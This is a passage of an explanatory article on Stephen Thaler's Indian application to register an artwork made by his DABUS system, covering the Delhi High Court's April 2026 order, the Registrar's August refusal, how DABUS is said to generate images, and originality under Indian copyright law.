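# Stephen Thaler's Indian copyright application for an AI-made artwork: the Delhi High Court order of April 2026 and what followed

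## What is the case about, and what does copyright law ask?

*Stephen Thaler v. Registrar of Copyrights* is an appeal in the Delhi High Court about who should be named in India's copyright register for an AI-generated picture, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, says that DABUS (Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience), a neural-network system he built, made the picture on its own. In 2022 he applied to register it, listing DABUS as the author and himself as the owner. The Registrar of Copyrights, who heads India's Copyright Office and decides such applications, refused the application in August 2026.

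As of December 2026 the appeal has barely begun. The court has issued notice, meaning that it has called on the Registrar to respond, and the next hearing is in March 2027, according to Thyagarajan, in *Delhi High Court to examine whether AI can be recognised as author*, a report for the legal news site Bar and Bench. The stages so far:

- 2022: Thaler files the application.
- 9 April 2026: the High Court, on Thaler's complaint of delay, asks the Registrar to decide it, preferably within eight weeks of the hearing (the April order).
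- 31 August 2026: the Registrar finds the picture original and Thaler the person who caused it to be created, but rejects the application because Thaler insists on naming DABUS as author (the August decision).
- 26 November 2026: the High Court issues notice on Thaler's appeal.

The official documents give different filing dates. The Indian Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Order* (2026), the full text of the August decision, gives 3 May 2022. The April order, the Delhi High Court's *Dr. Stephen L. Thaler versus Union of India & Anr* (2026), records Thaler's own date as 29 March 2022. The difference affects nothing in either order.

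In August, the Registrar refused Thaler's application despite thinking that the picture was good enough for copyright and that Thaler could be its author. This was possible because copyright law treats these as separate questions. The case concerns what an AI system produces, not the use of protected works to train one. *OpenAI Asks Delhi HC To Rule Copyright Law Cannot Cover Overseas AI* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) covers a suit about training, brought by the news agency ANI against OpenAI in the same court.

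### The people and the picture

Thaler has a doctorate in physics and runs a technology company, Imagination Engines. He has spent years using DABUS as a test case. According to ThePrint's *If AI creates, who is the author* (2026), he has sought patents in 18 jurisdictions naming DABUS as the inventor, and only South Africa has clearly granted one. He has pursued copyright in just two countries, the United States, where he lost, and now India.

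Thaler also has a second appeal in the Delhi High Court, against the Indian Patent Office. It is easy to confuse with the copyright case but does not concern the picture. In that appeal, Thaler argues that Indian patent law does not require an inventor to be human, according to Thyagarajan's *Can AI be considered inventor under patent law*.

Ryan Abbott, a professor of law and health sciences at the University of Surrey, is Thaler's authorised representative in India. He appeared alongside Thaler's lawyers in the High Court and before the Registrar. Abbott heads the Artificial Inventor Project, which runs unpaid test cases around the world on inventions and creative works generated by AI systems, including the DABUS patent applications.

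Thaler's lead counsel, the intellectual-property lawyer Ankit Sahni, had already sought to have an AI system named as an author before he defended the DABUS application in 2026. In 2020 he obtained an Indian registration for "Suryast", an AI-generated artwork, which listed him and an AI system named RAGHAV as co-authors. The Copyright Office later sent him a withdrawal notice and asked what legal status RAGHAV had as an author.

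To get independent advice, the Registrar, Unnat P. Pandit, appointed the senior advocate Rajeshwari Hariharan as amicus curiae in May 2026. An amicus curiae is a lawyer who assists the decision-maker and represents neither side, and Hariharan served without a fee. Her submissions favoured Thaler on whether the picture was original, but not on whether DABUS could be its author. The Registrar reached similar conclusions on both questions.

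Thaler's side has not been entirely consistent about what it wants. In April 2026 Chirag Ahluwalia, another of Thaler's lawyers, told ThePrint that the purpose of such litigation was to push the boundaries of the law, and that the issue was "the recognition of AI as an author". In a second ThePrint report he said, a little more carefully, that the case "squarely raises the question" of whether a system like DABUS can be an author. After the August decision, however, Abbott (2026) wrote in *Indian Copyright Office makes landmark decision on AI-generated works* that the planned appeal would seek to have Thaler himself recognised as author and producer. Abbott's university published this as expert comment, but he was writing as a member of Thaler's team ("we had proposed"), so it is best read as one side's account.

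PetaPixel's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear AI Image Copyright Case* (2026) describes the picture as train tracks running into a stone tunnel, surrounded by dense vegetation in vivid greens and purples. The picture is dreamlike enough that Techdirt's *Stephen Thaler’s Legendary AI Copyright Losing Streak Ends* instead describes a portal and "plant-like imagery". According to the Indian application, Thaler first published the picture in the United States in 2016.

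Thaler says he trained DABUS on his own photographs and text he selected, but gave it no prompt and did not choose the final composition. He differs from the many artists who use AI as a tool and ask for copyright in the result. Techdirt, writing about his American case, called his position "the maximalist claim" that the AI did all of it and he should have the copyright anyway because he owns the AI.

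### Original, by whom, and whose?

Copyright gives its owner control over copying, publishing and adapting a work such as a book, a song or a picture. Whether someone holds it depends on whether the work is original, who its author is, and who owns the rights. For most pictures, people don't need to separate these questions, because the painter made something new, is its author and owns the copyright. Business Standard's *AI Copyright* (2026) sensibly presented the August decision to general readers as an exercise in separating them.

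They can differ in an ordinary workplace. Suppose a toy company's staff illustrator draws a bear for a box lid.

The drawing must be original, which is a low bar in copyright. The illustrator must not have copied the bear from someone else, and the drawing must show at least a minimal degree of creativity, the standard India's Supreme Court set in a 2008 case, *Eastern Book Company v. D.B. Modak*. The drawing need not be good, or new in the way an invention must be. If the illustrator simply traced a rival's bear, the tracing has no new copyright and the other questions don't arise.

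India's Copyright Act, 1957 (the Act) treats the artist as the author of a drawing, so an illustrator who is paid wages by an employer to make one is still its author.

Under Section 17, the author is generally the first owner of the copyright, which vests when the work comes into existence. One exception covers employees. If someone makes a work in the course of a job, the employer, such as a company, is the first owner unless the two have agreed otherwise.

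Small changes to the facts can change who owns the copyright without changing who the author is. Goel, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property 2026*, a guide to Indian law by practising lawyers, note that independent contractors keep their copyright unless they expressly assign it in writing. So if the bear came from a freelancer, the toy company would need a signed assignment. But for commissioned photographs, portraits and films, the customer is normally the first owner.

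In each of these variations, an owner who is not the author holds the copyright through an employment contract, a commission or a signed assignment. Thaler's application also named one party as author and another as owner, which is not a problem in itself. But DABUS cannot enter an employment contract or sign an assignment, and the Registrar found no other way under the Act for the copyright to pass from it to Thaler.

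The author's identity matters even when somebody else owns the rights, because ownership starts with the author and a mistake about authorship can undermine later claims to own the work. Authors also have rights of their own. Under Section 57 of the Act, an author can claim authorship of the work and object to certain treatment of it. These "moral rights" are separate from the economic rights that an owner can license or sell. When the Copyright Office wrote to Thaler with objections in May 2026, it cited moral rights and the rules on how long copyright lasts as signs that the Act was written with a human author in mind.

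### Who counts as a "person"

The Act has no single definition of an author. Section 2(d) assigns an author to each kind of work: the composer of a piece of music, the artist of a painting or drawing, the person who takes a photograph, the producer of a film or sound recording. This case centres on the sixth and last clause, Section 2(d)(vi). Under that clause, in the Indian Copyright Office's text of *The Copyright Act, 1957*, the author of "any literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work which is computer-generated" is "the person who causes the work to be created".

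Parliament added this clause in 1994, long before AI systems could generate images from text prompts. The Act defines "computer" broadly, as including any electronic or similar device with "information processing capabilities", but it doesn't define "computer-generated" or what it means to "cause" a work "to be created". Goel and colleagues consider it unresolved whether prompting or operating an AI system counts as causing a work to be created.

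The word "person" has a settled legal meaning wider than its everyday one. A natural person is a human being. A juristic person is a non-human entity that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. The usual example is a company, which can own a building, sign a contract, sue and be sued, though it has no body or mind. Indian law goes further than many systems and, for limited purposes, treats a Hindu idol as a juristic person, with a human manager to act on its behalf.

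Under the Act, an author does not always have to be human. A film's author is its producer, whom the Act defines as the person "who takes the initiative and responsibility for making the work", and a film company can be that person. Thaler's lawyers relied heavily on this, arguing that if a company can be the author of a film, the word "person" cannot be limited to human beings for computer-generated art.

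Extending legal personhood from companies to software would be a big step, though. A company is a person because a statute makes it one when it is incorporated, before any question of authorship arises. In its August decision, the Indian Copyright Office said that legal persons under the Act can own property, enter into contracts, assign rights, bring proceedings and bear liabilities. No Indian statute gives software any of these capacities. Legal personhood does not depend on intelligence, so a newborn child and a dormant shell company both have it, while a system that can paint does not unless the law grants it.

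The remaining dispute is over two words in Section 2(d)(vi), "person" and "causes". The first question is whether DABUS is a "person". The second is who "causes" a picture to exist when one party builds, trains and starts a system and the system then determines the image. The Registrar decided that DABUS is not a person and that Thaler, not DABUS, caused the picture to exist. According to the Registrar, Thaler had offered to be entered as author only if the Office also recognised DABUS as the picture's generator.

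### What registration adds

Thaler does not need the Registrar's approval to have copyright. In India, copyright comes into existence with the work, and registration is optional. The Copyright Office states in its list of frequently asked questions, reproduced by Legal 500, that acquiring copyright "is automatic and it does not require any formality". In 2021, the Bombay High Court held in *Sanjay Soya Pvt. Ltd. v. Narayani Trading Company* that the Act does not make registration mandatory, according to Mondaq's summary of the case.

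A copyright registration serves as evidence. Under Section 48, in the Indian Copyright Office's text of the Act, the Register of Copyrights is prima facie evidence of the particulars in it, so a court will take an entry as correct until somebody shows that it is wrong. If a publisher in Mumbai started selling posters of "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" and Thaler sued, he could submit a registration certificate, and the publisher would have to disprove it. Without a registration, Thaler would have to prove authorship and ownership himself.

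The register is also useful when there is no dispute. Anyone can inspect it, so a publisher who wants to print the posters lawfully can look up whom to ask for a licence. The Registrar relied on this in the August decision. If the register showed one name as author and another as owner, with no legal connection between them, the publisher could not tell whether the supposed owner had anything to license, and might pay one claimant and then be sued by another.

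The rejection therefore did not take any copyright away from Thaler. If the Registrar is right that Thaler caused the picture to be created, any copyright it has in India arose without registration and survives the refusal. Little money appears to be at stake, since the Registrar noted that nobody else claims the picture. Registration is probably attractive for a test case because the application form has a column for the author, and an official has to decide whether to accept the name entered there.

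## How does Thaler say DABUS made the picture?

Thaler wants DABUS named in the author column because he says the system, not he, determined what the picture looks like. His lawyers explained the process to the Registrar in 2026, and the Indian Copyright Office set out their explanation in its August decision, attributing it to Thaler. They described six stages: training, association formation, perturbation, monitoring and detection, stabilisation and reinforcement, and output.

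DABUS consists of many artificial neural networks, which Thaler calls modules. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical connections, or weights. The Registrar's summary of the six stages is brief. *Device and Method for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience* (Thaler, 2015), a US patent application, explains the general design at length but does not describe how this picture was made.

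### The six stages

In training, the modules learn patterns from pictures and words. A typical module described in the patent application learns to reproduce its input. The copy is close to the original if the input resembles something the module has already learned, and poor otherwise. Thaler calls the difference between input and copy the "reconstruction error", and a low error is a sign of recognition.

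Association formation uses that sign to join modules together. One module's output goes to the others until one recognises it and sends out its own pattern, and this repeats until a chain forms. Thaler gave Weber a simpler example in *The inventor who fell in love with his AI*, a 2023 profile for The Economist's 1843 magazine. Suppose one network has learned wheels and another axles. Because wheels and axles are both round, both networks respond to an axle, and so they link up. Thaler (2021), in *Vast Topological Learning and Sentient AGI*, describes the resulting concepts as "chained associative memories". For the picture, the chains are supposed to have connected visual material with words.

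A chain of intact memories would only reproduce what the system had learned, so the third stage, perturbation, adds random noise to the weights. Thaler measures the noise as the average change in the weights from their trained values. With little noise, a network produces mostly intact memories. Just above a critical level, it produces plausible variations, which resemble its training material without matching any of it. With even more noise, it produces nonsense. In his musical example, 10,000 modules have each learned a random four-note melody. Noise in one module produces a theme, the module with the closest memory supplies the next bar, and the chain often loops back to where it started, making a new tune.

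Thaler's design then uses a "thalamobot", named after the brain's thalamus, to monitor the chains and detect the few interesting ones among the many dull ones. In one version, a screen displays the activity of the modules and a camera films the screen. A filter that has adapted to the usual patterns lets only unusual ones through. Timing is another clue, since Thaler reports that novel patterns arrive more slowly and irregularly than memories do.

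Stabilisation and reinforcement decide which chain lasts. The Registrar recorded only that the system strengthens a pathway once its activation reaches a threshold. The patent application adds that some modules, which Thaler calls "hot buttons", stand for reward or penalty. The system strengthens the links of a chain that connects to a reward, and can add noise to break up a chain that connects to a penalty. The contents of the hot buttons therefore partly determine which images survive.

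Finally, an output module converts the surviving chain into a picture. This is the least detailed part of the account. The patent application has worked examples for melodies but not for pictures, and the Registrar's summary describes the step in one sentence. Imagination Engines' *Machine Generated Art*, an undated page from Thaler's company, adds that DABUS rendered its scenes whole, at 640 by 480 pixels, rather than replacing patches of existing photographs.

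### What Thaler put in

According to the August decision, Thaler supplied:

- photographs he had taken himself
- selected thesaurus entries
- English sentences
- brief descriptions linking the pictures to the words.

Thaler says he supplied no text prompt and nobody intervened while the system generated its output. His lawyers called his contribution "antecedent", meaning it ended before the picture began to form.

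Thaler's contribution was still large. In June 2026 the Registrar asked whether DABUS had designed its own architecture, written its own source code, chosen its own training method and trained itself. Thaler's side accepted that he had conceived, developed, configured and trained it. The biographical note under his article *Artificial Intelligence* (2016), in the online magazine Urbasm, gives DABUS more credit, describing it as a brain simulation that "has built itself".

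The process differs from how most people now make pictures with AI. They type a description into a text-to-image generator, which produces a matching image. Many of these generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images by training on enormous collections of captioned pictures, mostly made by strangers. To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt. *Götterfunke* (Knappe, 2024) treats the release of powerful generators in 2022 as a turning point because they let anyone create what would once have passed for remarkable art.

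According to Thaler, DABUS works without a user's prompt. Its noise goes into the connections between and within networks, whereas a diffusion model's noise is in the image itself. But Thaler's brief descriptions seem to have served roughly the same purpose as the captions used to train commercial image generators. It is also not unusual for a system to make pictures without a prompt. By the late 2010s, generative adversarial networks, an earlier kind of image generator, were producing realistic faces from random numbers alone. The lack of a prompt means that nobody described the picture in advance, but it does not show that the system had intentions of its own.

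Thaler drew a sharper contrast in a 2023 interview, IPWatchdog's *AI Inventorship*. He said that DABUS "has no clearcut goals" and keeps combining what it has learned when nobody is using it, while a chatbot lies dormant. He also said that there was "no training data per se", because ordinary training pairs each input with a desired output, whereas DABUS absorbs patterns as memories. This seems to conflict with the account he later gave in India, in which modules train on "visual and linguistic datasets". The technical difference may be real, but the system still learned from material, which in this case Thaler had chosen.

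### The "dying" network

Thaler's company, Imagination Engines, also writes that "out of pure curiosity" it allowed connections within DABUS to be cut at random to simulate a dying brain. It says "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" was one of the resulting images and credits DABUS with the title as well.

Thaler had been damaging neural networks for decades by then. He told Weber that on Christmas Eve 1988 he destroyed parts of a network that had learned Christmas carols, and it produced the line "All men go to good earth in an eternal silent night". Imagination Engines' *Stephen L. Thaler, Ph.D* traces his later inventions to such experiments. Thaler nearly died at age two after swallowing quinine pills and kerosene, and he remembers seeing a dark tunnel with a bright light. Weber noticed that this resembles the tunnel in the picture. It could be a coincidence, though Thaler chose the photographs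 that DABUS learned from.

The August decision describes perturbation as a "systematic variation in internal activation states", which is hard to recognise as the snipping. Perhaps the lawyers chose a drier description. More importantly, the decision's list of inputs omits a hot button. Imagination Engines displays some of the elements that went into the picture and says the most important was an image of a zone plate, a pattern of concentric rings used in optics to focus light. This image, which the company itself says a human put there, served as a hot button, so when a chain of modules connected to it, the system reinforced the whole chain.

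Imagination Engines compares installing a hot button to the way evolution gives people an innate response to pain or hunger, and maintains that DABUS then "parted ways with humans". The comparison is fair up to a point, since installing a hot button is not the same as composing a picture, but a person still set part of the standard by which the system kept some images and lost others. This weakens the claim of autonomy more than the photographs do, because it concerns how images were selected as well as the raw material.

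### DABUS or the "Creativity Machine"?

Thaler's US application, filed on 3 November 2018 for a picture with the same title, did not name DABUS, unlike the Indian one. It listed the author as the "Creativity Machine" and described the work as "Created autonomously by machine", according to the complaint in Brown Neri Smith & Khan's *Appellant's Appendix* (2024), a set of court papers from Thaler's American lawyers.

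DABUS and the Creativity Machine are different designs. A Creativity Machine, which Thaler patented in the 1990s, needs only two networks. One generates ideas under the influence of noise, and the other judges them and turns the noise up or down. DABUS has many networks, and its ideas take the form of chains between them. On a page comparing the two, Imagination Engines calls DABUS "an altogether different proposition from Creativity Machines" and says nobody can identify a separate generator or critic inside it.

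Elsewhere Thaler treats DABUS as a kind of Creativity Machine. His patent application describes the new system as "an enhanced manner of operation of Creativity Machines", and *Machine Generated Art* calls DABUS an "advanced form" of one. The American law firm Miller Nash, writing about Thaler's motion in the US case, took "Creativity Machine" to be just the motion's name for DABUS. Thaler does not appear to have explained publicly why the two applications differ. The most likely explanation is that he uses the older term, which he has marked as a registered trademark, for the whole family of systems.

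Whether the system is called DABUS or a Creativity Machine has some bearing on how autonomous it was. When IPWatchdog asked how much people contribute to different kinds of AI, Thaler said that people assemble the training data for Creativity Machines and optimise the networks and learning settings. He said they "occasionally correct" DABUS as a parent would. By his account, people contributed more to the picture if a Creativity Machine in the narrow sense made it than if DABUS did.

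Imagination Engines and Weber's profile both date the picture to 2012. Thaler published it in May 2016, which fits the publication date in the Indian application. It appeared in the Urbasm article among about twenty images running from "heavenly visions" to "more hellish ones", and Imagination Engines added copyright notices that year. The article makes the attribution less clear, however, because Thaler credits everything in it to a patent he obtained in 1997, well before DABUS, while the note about him at the end names DABUS.

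Thaler's patent application for DABUS dates back to a first filing in January 2014, two years after the picture. It is evidence of how he described the design then, and the machine he ran in 2012 may have been different. The delay itself is not suspicious, since an inventor can build a system before trying to patent it.

### Has anyone checked?

Nobody outside Thaler's company appears to have published a test of how DABUS made this picture, or a reproduction of the process. The officials who dealt with his applications did not need one. According to the complaint in Brown Neri Smith & Khan's appendix, the US Copyright Office accepted that the work was autonomous and refused it for lack of a human author. In the same complaint, Thaler's lawyers point out that the Office "does not test, or have a means to test" whether a work is AI-generated. They were arguing that other applicants could hide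 their use of AI, but the Office is equally unable to check an applicant's claim that AI did everything.

In May 2026, the Indian Copyright Office told Thaler that the picture came from a "non-conscious, statistical pattern completion process". The Office was disputing his interpretation of the process and offered no experiment of its own. The Registrar later relied on the "technical explanation and material placed on record" and confined his finding of originality to that material.

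Weber, the closest there is to an outside witness, visited DABUS in St Louis about a decade after the picture was made. He saw four computer towers, an array of screens with red lines moving across them, and a camera filming the screens. So a machine exists, and it resembles the one in the patent application, but it was analysing the stock market when he saw it. Weber also asked the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who looked through Thaler's website and replied, "My BS detectors scream." Koch was addressing whether machines can be conscious, not whether this one can produce a picture unaided. An older paper, *Can Artificial Intelligence Have a Near-Death Experience?* (Gunn, 1998), used literary theory, not a test, to argue that an earlier Thaler program could not fully simulate human intelligence or experience.

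Thaler's narrower claim, that nobody prompted the system or decided on the composition, is plausible. Noisy networks can produce images that nobody planned, and his description of how this happens has been fairly consistent since 2015. His company's claim that DABUS is "an autonomous and feeling machine intelligence" has no comparable support, and the copyright application does not depend on it.

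To check even the narrower claim, an outsider would need the 2012 program, the photographs and word lists, the hot buttons and a log of the run. It would also help to know how many images the run produced and who decided which to keep. The outsider could then remove the zone plate and see whether the system still made pictures like this one. Thaler described DABUS to IPWatchdog as "a proof-of-principle experiment conducted by just one person", so he probably controls any such records.

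## What did the Delhi High Court order in April 2026?

The Delhi High Court asked the Registrar to decide Thaler's application sooner. Justice Tushar Rao Gedela did not rule on whether software can be an author or tell the Registrar to accept the application. Thaler had gone to court because he had waited about four years for a decision that usually takes a few months.

### How an application normally proceeds

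Section 45 of the Act, in the chapter that the Copyright Office's *Registration of Copyright* reproduces, allows an author, publisher, owner or anyone else with an interest in the copyright to apply. The detailed procedure is in Rule 70 of the Copyright Rules, 2013, part of a chapter with the same name, the Copyright Office's *Registration of Copyright*. Together with the answers to common questions on IP India, the government's intellectual-property website, it gives the usual sequence:

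1. The applicant files a form and a fee, and notifies anyone else who claims an interest in the work.
2. The Office waits 30 days for objections.
3. An examiner checks the application.
4. If the examiner finds a problem, the Office sends a discrepancy letter, and the applicant ordinarily has 45 days to fix it.
5. If the Office is still not satisfied, it holds a hearing. The Registrar cannot reject any application without offering one.
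6. The Registrar enters the work in the register or rejects the application.

The Copyright Office's *Practice and Procedure Manual* (2018), a draft guide for examiners of literary works, adds that a Deputy Registrar normally directs each application, using powers the Registrar has delegated.

IP India estimates that all this takes around two to three months. Rule 70 gives other people 30 days to object but sets no deadline for the Registrar's decision, so an application can stall without anyone clearly breaking the rule.

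An owner who is not the author must enclose a "no objection certificate" from the author, which was awkward for Thaler from the start because DABUS cannot sign one.

### Four years of waiting

The Office sent its discrepancy letter on 31 July 2023, about fifteen months after Thaler applied, so the application had already been long delayed before the silence he later complained about.

Accounts of the letter differ slightly. In its August decision, the Indian Copyright Office describes it as a request to identify a legally recognised author, "whether natural or juristic", and to supply the certificate or other proof of title if the author was not the applicant. ThePrint's *AI-generated art covered by India’s copyright law?* (2026), which drew on Thaler's petition, reported a demand for a "natural person", which would have excluded companies as well as software.

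Thaler's lawyers replied on 25 August 2023, well within the usual 45 days. On 26 February 2024, the Office scheduled a hearing before the Deputy Registrar for 5 March. Thaler's counsel wrote back the same day to ask for an adjournment to 15 March, which ThePrint attributed to overseas travel, but the Office never sent another date.

Thaler's side thus caused the first ten days of this delay, and the Office caused the next two years. The April order mentions no reminder from his lawyers during that time, so it is unclear how hard they pressed for a new hearing.

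The August decision does not mention that the Office scheduled a hearing in 2024 and then let it lapse. Its procedural history goes straight from the Office's dissatisfaction with Thaler's 2023 reply to a hearing notice of 8 April 2026.

The two official filing dates are 29 March and 3 May 2022. Thaler may have counted from the day he submitted the form, and the Office from the day it had everything it needed, but neither document explains the difference.

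### What a writ of mandamus can do

In early 2026 Thaler petitioned the High Court under Article 226 of the Constitution, which lets High Courts issue writs, or formal orders, to public authorities. He asked for a writ of mandamus, which orders an authority to perform a legal duty. According to ThePrint, he argued that the Office's inaction was arbitrary and "causing serious prejudice".

When an official will not make a decision, a court can issue a writ of mandamus ordering the official to make one, but it normally leaves the outcome to the official.

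In *State of Kerala and Others Versus Kandath Distilleries* (2013), the Supreme Court of India said that when a statute gives an authority discretion, the authority has to make the decision itself, and a court should not make it instead. A firm that wanted to open a distillery said it had applied for a licence in 1987. After years of refusals and lawsuits, the Kerala High Court ordered the state government to grant one. The Supreme Court overturned that order. At most, the High Court could have told the government to consider the application.

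Nobody in India has a right to a distillery licence, though, and the judges contrasted it with a licence to drive a cab or open a grocery. Copyright registration seems closer to a grocery licence. Under Rule 70, the Registrar "shall" enter the particulars if nobody objects within 30 days and he is satisfied that they are correct. A court might therefore have more room to order registration than to order a distillery licence. But in April 2026 the Registrar had not yet decided whether he was satisfied.

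Despite the limit on mandamus, officials cannot put off a decision forever. In another case, reported by SCC Online, two Supreme Court judges said that High Courts are "duty bound" to issue the writ when an authority has failed to use its discretion. However, a direction to consider a claim does not require the authority to accept it. In *A.P.S.R.T.C. & Ors vs G. Srinivas Reddy & Ors* (2006), a dispute over whether contract labourers should become permanent staff, the Supreme Court held that a direction to consider the workers' claims did not entitle them to the jobs. As Tax Management India summarises the judgment, the authority had to consider the facts and decide according to law.

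Thaler's request stayed within these limits. As Justice Gedela described the petition, it asked the court to order the Registrar to decide the application, but did not ask it to order registration of the picture or declare DABUS its author.

### What the order says

The Delhi High Court dealt with the petition in one hearing, on 9 April. Its order is three pages long, and about half of it covers the history of the application.

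The government's lawyer, Gaurav Barathi, then handed Thaler's lead counsel, Ankit Sahni, a letter in the courtroom. It was dated 8 April, the day before, and in it the Registrar gave Thaler a hearing on 27 April. The petition probably prompted the letter, since Thaler had gone two years without a hearing date, though a commentary on Mondaq says the Registrar issued it "coincidentally".

Sahni responded that the court could dispose of the petition "as satisfied". This was a considerable concession, because Thaler had asked for a decision and had so far received only a hearing date, which the Office had given him before. If Justice Gedela had simply agreed, nothing in the order would have discouraged the Office from staying silent for another two years.

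He also thought it appropriate "to request the Registrar of Copyrights to expedite the hearing", because the application dated from 2022 and the Office had fixed no hearing since March 2024. The Registrar should "preferably conclude the same within eight (8) weeks" of 27 April. He allowed the petition "in above terms" and made no order on costs.

Thaler won only what those terms gave him, even though "allowed" sounds like a victory. The judge may have used "request" partly out of courtesy towards a public official. "Preferably" is harder to dismiss as courtesy, because it leaves the Registrar free to take longer if he has a reason.

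In the Kandath litigation, by contrast, a High Court judge in 2006 "directed" Kerala's government to reconsider the distillery application within two months and told it which year's conditions to apply. When the government refused again on other grounds, the judge thought it had probably committed contempt of court, and a senior official had to appear in person and apologise. It is hard to see how the April order could have led to anything similar, since Justice Gedela had asked for speed without requiring it.

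It is also unclear what he wanted finished in eight weeks. Grammatically, "the same" refers to the hearing, not the decision. Most reports took him to mean the decision, which makes sense because Thaler had asked for one and a prompt hearing would be of little use if no ruling followed. But the literal reading is still possible, and how late the Registrar was depends on which reading is right.

### The headlines

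Much of the coverage made the order sound stronger than it was. Business Standard's headline, *HC sets deadline for copyright office to register AI artwork* (Mishra, 2026), was the furthest from the order's text. Justice Gedela set no firm deadline and did not ask anyone to register the picture. Mishra's opening sentence was more accurate, saying that the court had "asked" the Office for a final decision.

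Other sources got the subject of the order right but overstated its force. Asia IP's *Delhi High Court to copyright office* (2026) reported that the court had "ordered" a decision within eight weeks. Singhal (2026), in *Can the Indian Copyright Act Accommodate Fully Autonomous AI Generated Output?*, wrote that it had "directed" the Registrar to rule in that time. Bar and Bench (2026) also first reported a direction to decide within eight weeks, but included the word "preferably" further down. Even the Mondaq commentary, which correctly called the order a small procedural step with no ruling on AI authorship, described the eight weeks as a "firm direction".

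ThePrint made a different mistake by presenting the hearing as a debate about AI. It wrote that the High Court "posed" the question of whether copyright can protect AI-generated art. The judge may have discussed this aloud, but his order doesn't include the question or the words "artificial intelligence", "DABUS" or "author". Apart from the picture's title, nothing in the order distinguishes the case from that of any artist whose paperwork had gone missing for two years.

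On the morning of the hearing, Patel (2026) reported in *AI pioneer Stephen Thaler sues Indian government over copyright deadlock* that Thaler was complaining about the delay and wanted DABUS's art recognised. That fairly describes his wider aim, but the petition could only help with the delay, by getting him a decision that he could then challenge.

The court did not set a deadline for registering the picture. The Registrar was free to refuse, so his August decision did not defy the order.

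### From the first hearing to the decision

The Registrar started promptly, although the two official documents give different dates for the hearing. According to the April order, the letter of 8 April set the hearing for 27 April, a date the order repeats twice. According to the August decision, the same letter set it for 29 April, and the hearing took place that day. Justice Gedela had the letter in front of him, so the Office probably fixed 27 April first, then moved the hearing by two days and later recorded only the new date.

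According to the August decision, the letter also told Thaler that his 2023 reply was unsatisfactory. It called him to a hearing under the part of Rule 70 that requires one before a rejection. Refusal was therefore a real possibility from the beginning. The case then went as follows:

- 29 April: the first hearing.
- 7 May: the Office sends seven numbered objections, which add the picture's originality to the earlier questions about its author and owner.
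- 13 May: the Registrar appoints Rajeshwari Hariharan as amicus curiae.
- 20 May: Thaler's side replies to the objections.
- 25 May: the second hearing, with Hariharan present and Ryan Abbott attending by video.
- 12 June: the Office sends five more questions, about who built and trained DABUS and whether it is a legal person.
- 24 June: the third hearing. The Registrar offers Thaler the chance to name himself as author, Thaler declines, and the Registrar reserves his decision.
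- 31 August: the Registrar rejects the application.

Intepat's *DABUS Denied Copyright Authorship in India*, a law firm's summary of the decision, gives the same three hearing dates.

Eight weeks from 27 April ended on 22 June. The Registrar was ten weeks late if Justice Gedela was asking for a decision by then, but two days late if he was asking only for the hearing to end. The eight weeks ended on 24 June, the day of the last hearing, if they are counted from 29 April, when the first hearing actually took place. This may be a coincidence, but it means the Registrar could plausibly say that he had done what the judge asked.

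The Registrar also had reasons for taking longer. In 2024 the Office had planned a single hearing before a Deputy Registrar, but two years later the Registrar decided the case himself after three hearings. He said he had appointed an amicus because the issues had implications "extending beyond the present application". His decision has about 190 numbered paragraphs.

However, the Office was responsible for some of the extra time. It had known since 2022 that the application named a machine as author, but it did not ask who had designed and trained DABUS until 12 June 2026, ten days before the eight weeks ran out. It could have asked this in its first letter, in 2023.

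## Is the picture original under Indian law?

In his first finding, which favoured Thaler, the Registrar held that "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" is original, although his own Office had suggested in May that a neural network's output could not be. He had reasonable grounds for thinking the picture was not a copy. He was less convincing on the skill and judgment that Indian courts expect in an original work, because Thaler says no person composed this one.

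Under Section 13 of the Act, copyright exists in "original literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works", as well as in films and sound recordings. The Act doesn't define "original", so its meaning comes from court decisions. The oldest one the Registrar used is *University of London Press v. University Tutorial Press*, an English case from 1916 about examination papers. Justice Peterson held that a work need not contain an original idea, because copyright concerns the expression of ideas. The expression must "originate from the author", who must not have copied it from another work.

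Section 13 has another condition that the Registrar did not discuss. If a work was first published in another country, its author must have been an Indian citizen at the time, unless the government has extended the Act to works from that country under Section 40. It has done so for the United States, where Thaler published the picture, so this condition is unlikely to matter.

### What the Supreme Court protected in *Modak*

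The main Indian authority on originality is the Supreme Court's decision in *Eastern Book Company & Ors. v. D.B. Modak & Anr* (2007), which lawyers usually cite as a 2008 case because it appeared in that year's law reports. Eastern Book Company publishes the Court's judgments in *Supreme Court Cases*. Its staff correct and annotate the raw text and add summaries (headnotes). Two rivals sold the judgments on CD-ROM, and the publisher accused them of copying its edited version word for word.

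Anyone in India may republish a court's judgment unless the court forbids it, so the publisher could claim only what its staff had added. The rivals had already conceded the headnotes. The judges went through the other additions and found that most did not qualify:

- cross-references to other law reports
- missing case names and page numbers
- headings for quoted statutes
- corrected spelling, punctuation and abbreviations.

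They accepted that this had taken "considerable labour" and made the judgments easier to read. But the skill involved was trivial, and labour and money alone are not enough for copyright.

A few additions did qualify. The publisher's editors had split and joined paragraphs, numbered them for internal reference, and marked which judges agreed or dissented. An editor has to read and understand a legal argument to divide it into paragraphs, and the judges said this took "careful consideration, discernment and choice". They ordered the rivals to stop using these features.

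The judges took their test from a 2004 Canadian case, *CCH Canadian v. Law Society of Upper Canada*. Under that test, an author must exercise enough skill and judgment that the work is not purely mechanical. The Canadian court had rejected a creativity requirement as too demanding. The Indian judges still asked for "a minimal degree of creativity", which is slightly inconsistent with the Canadian test but sets a low bar.

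They also said their ruling applied only to edited versions of court judgments. The Registrar applied its test to a picture without mentioning this limit. Indian courts had already used the test for other kinds of work, so he was following normal practice.

### Does creativity have to be human?

On 7 May 2026 the Indian Copyright Office told Thaler that *Modak* required creativity "arising from human intellectual effort". The Office asked how a neural network's statistical pattern recognition could meet that standard when he had admitted that no human exercised aesthetic judgment over the picture.

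The Office added the word "human" to the test the Supreme Court had stated, though this is a natural inference. The judges wrote of "brain work" and legal knowledge, and had no reason to consider whether a machine could have either.

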